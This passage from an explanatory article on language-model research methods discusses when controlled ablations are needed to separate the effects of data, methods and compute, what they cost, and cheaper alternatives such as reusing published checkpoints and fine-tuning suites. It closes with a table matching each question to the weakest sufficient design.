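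Interactions can also explain why good experiments seem to contradict each other. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced new abilities only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Teams that tested well-covered tasks could therefore have correctly reached a different conclusion from teams that tested unfamiliar ones.

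Measuring every interaction requires training every combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten optional ingredients make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 recipes, not counting repeat runs.

### Cost and unpublished results

DataDecide used about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours, although its largest models had only 1 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues used over a million GPU-hours for post-training alone. If each run cost $10 million, IBM's estimate for Granite 3 8B, comparing two recipes with three runs each would cost about $60 million. Some useful experiments take much less time. Li's roughly 240 runs took about 235 hours in total.

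The laboratories with the most compute can run larger ablations, but outsiders rarely see the results. Magnusson and colleagues note that even the team behind DCLM, a widely used open dataset, released its best data and a model trained on it, but not the models from the experiments it used to choose that data. If laboratories publish the changes that worked and not the others, the published ablations will make a typical change look more useful than it is, even if each one is correct.

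### Questions that need an ablation

The effect of a single data source is very hard to learn from existing models, because few public models differ in only one source. DataDecide isolates the effect of Reddit posts by training models in the same way on versions of Dolma with and without them.

Developers often introduce a new method along with new data. Separating their effects then requires an experiment that changes one at a time, no matter how many models with both changes or neither are available for comparison. Suppose a developer's model scores 40 with the old method and data, and 50 with the new method and data. The developer trains the two missing combinations and gets 42 with only the new method and 45 with only the new data. The method alone adds 2 points, the data alone adds 5, and the other 3 require both.

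A training recipe that nobody has released does not appear in leaderboard data. Researchers can use an observational formula to estimate its result if they assume that it resembles past recipes, but the recipe may be interesting because it differs from them. To find out how well it works, somebody has to train a model with it, preferably close to the intended size.

### Cheaper designs

Researchers can often avoid the full cost of training by using models from experiments that others have already run. For example, some Pythia models were trained on data with duplicates and others on data without them, so anyone can test both on a new benchmark to measure the effect of removing duplicates. Magnusson and colleagues published more than 30,000 saved copies of their models, which allow the same kind of comparison across 25 datasets. These comparisons are causal no matter who does the testing,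 because the original teams assigned the training data.

Saved copies also let researchers start an experiment partway through training, as Bansal and colleagues did. To test a data source, a team can continue training from a late copy, once with the source and once without it. This takes far less compute than two complete runs, but it measures the effect of adding the source late, which may differ from the effect of using it throughout training.

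Another option is to tune one base model in several ways. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, producing 1,070 models from 12 base models and 10 datasets. Some datasets, such as the general-purpose Alpaca, helped in nearly every case. For others, the benefit depended on the base model, and two datasets that had similar effects on one model could have conflicting effects on another. A base model also improved more when tuned on datasets it could already predict well. This last finding is weaker evidence of causation because the researchers assigned whole datasets, and datasets that are easy to predict may also be better in other ways.

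Released tuned models are rarely a good substitute for controlled training experiments. A survey in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found only two families, OLMo 2 and Mistral-7B, whose base and tuned models differed only by supervised fine-tuning. Other developers had added further training steps or released no suitable tuned version.

Researchers can answer a few questions with one training run. König and colleagues describe a study of tokenizers, which give common word fragments their own token and split rarer ones. Fragments just above and just below the cutoff are almost equally common, so comparing them shows the effect of having a token. The comparison is imperfect because all the fragments share one model, and what the model learns about one may change how it handles another.

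The table lists the least demanding design that can answer each kind of question, and what one must still assume.

| Question | Weakest sufficient design | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these models scores higher on a test? | Leaderboard with identical test conditions | The conditions suit all the models equally |
| How will a new model do on a hard task, given its other scores? | Observational scaling law | The new recipe affects the task only through the skills already measured |
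| How much of a gap between open models comes from test preparation? | Equal fine-tuning of all the models | Tuning removes differences in preparation but not in ability |
| What does more compute add under one recipe? | Model family with several sizes | The developer changed nothing else between sizes |
| What does a tuning method or dataset do to a particular base model? | Several tunings of that base, with repeated runs | Each tuning had suitable settings |
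| Does the benefit of a method depend on how far pretraining has gone? | Experiments from saved copies of one model | Other models develop in a similar way |
| What does one data source add to pretraining? | Ablation from scratch, or a published suite that varies the source | The effect is similar at the size of interest |
| Did a gain come from a method or from the data that came with it? | Ablation with all four combinations of old and new | Each combination had suitable settings |
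| Which dataset is best for a much larger model? | Ablations at several sizes, with a check near the target size | The ranking doesn't change over the remaining distance |
| How good is a recipe that nobody has released? | Training a model with it, near the intended size | One or a few runs are typical of the recipe |
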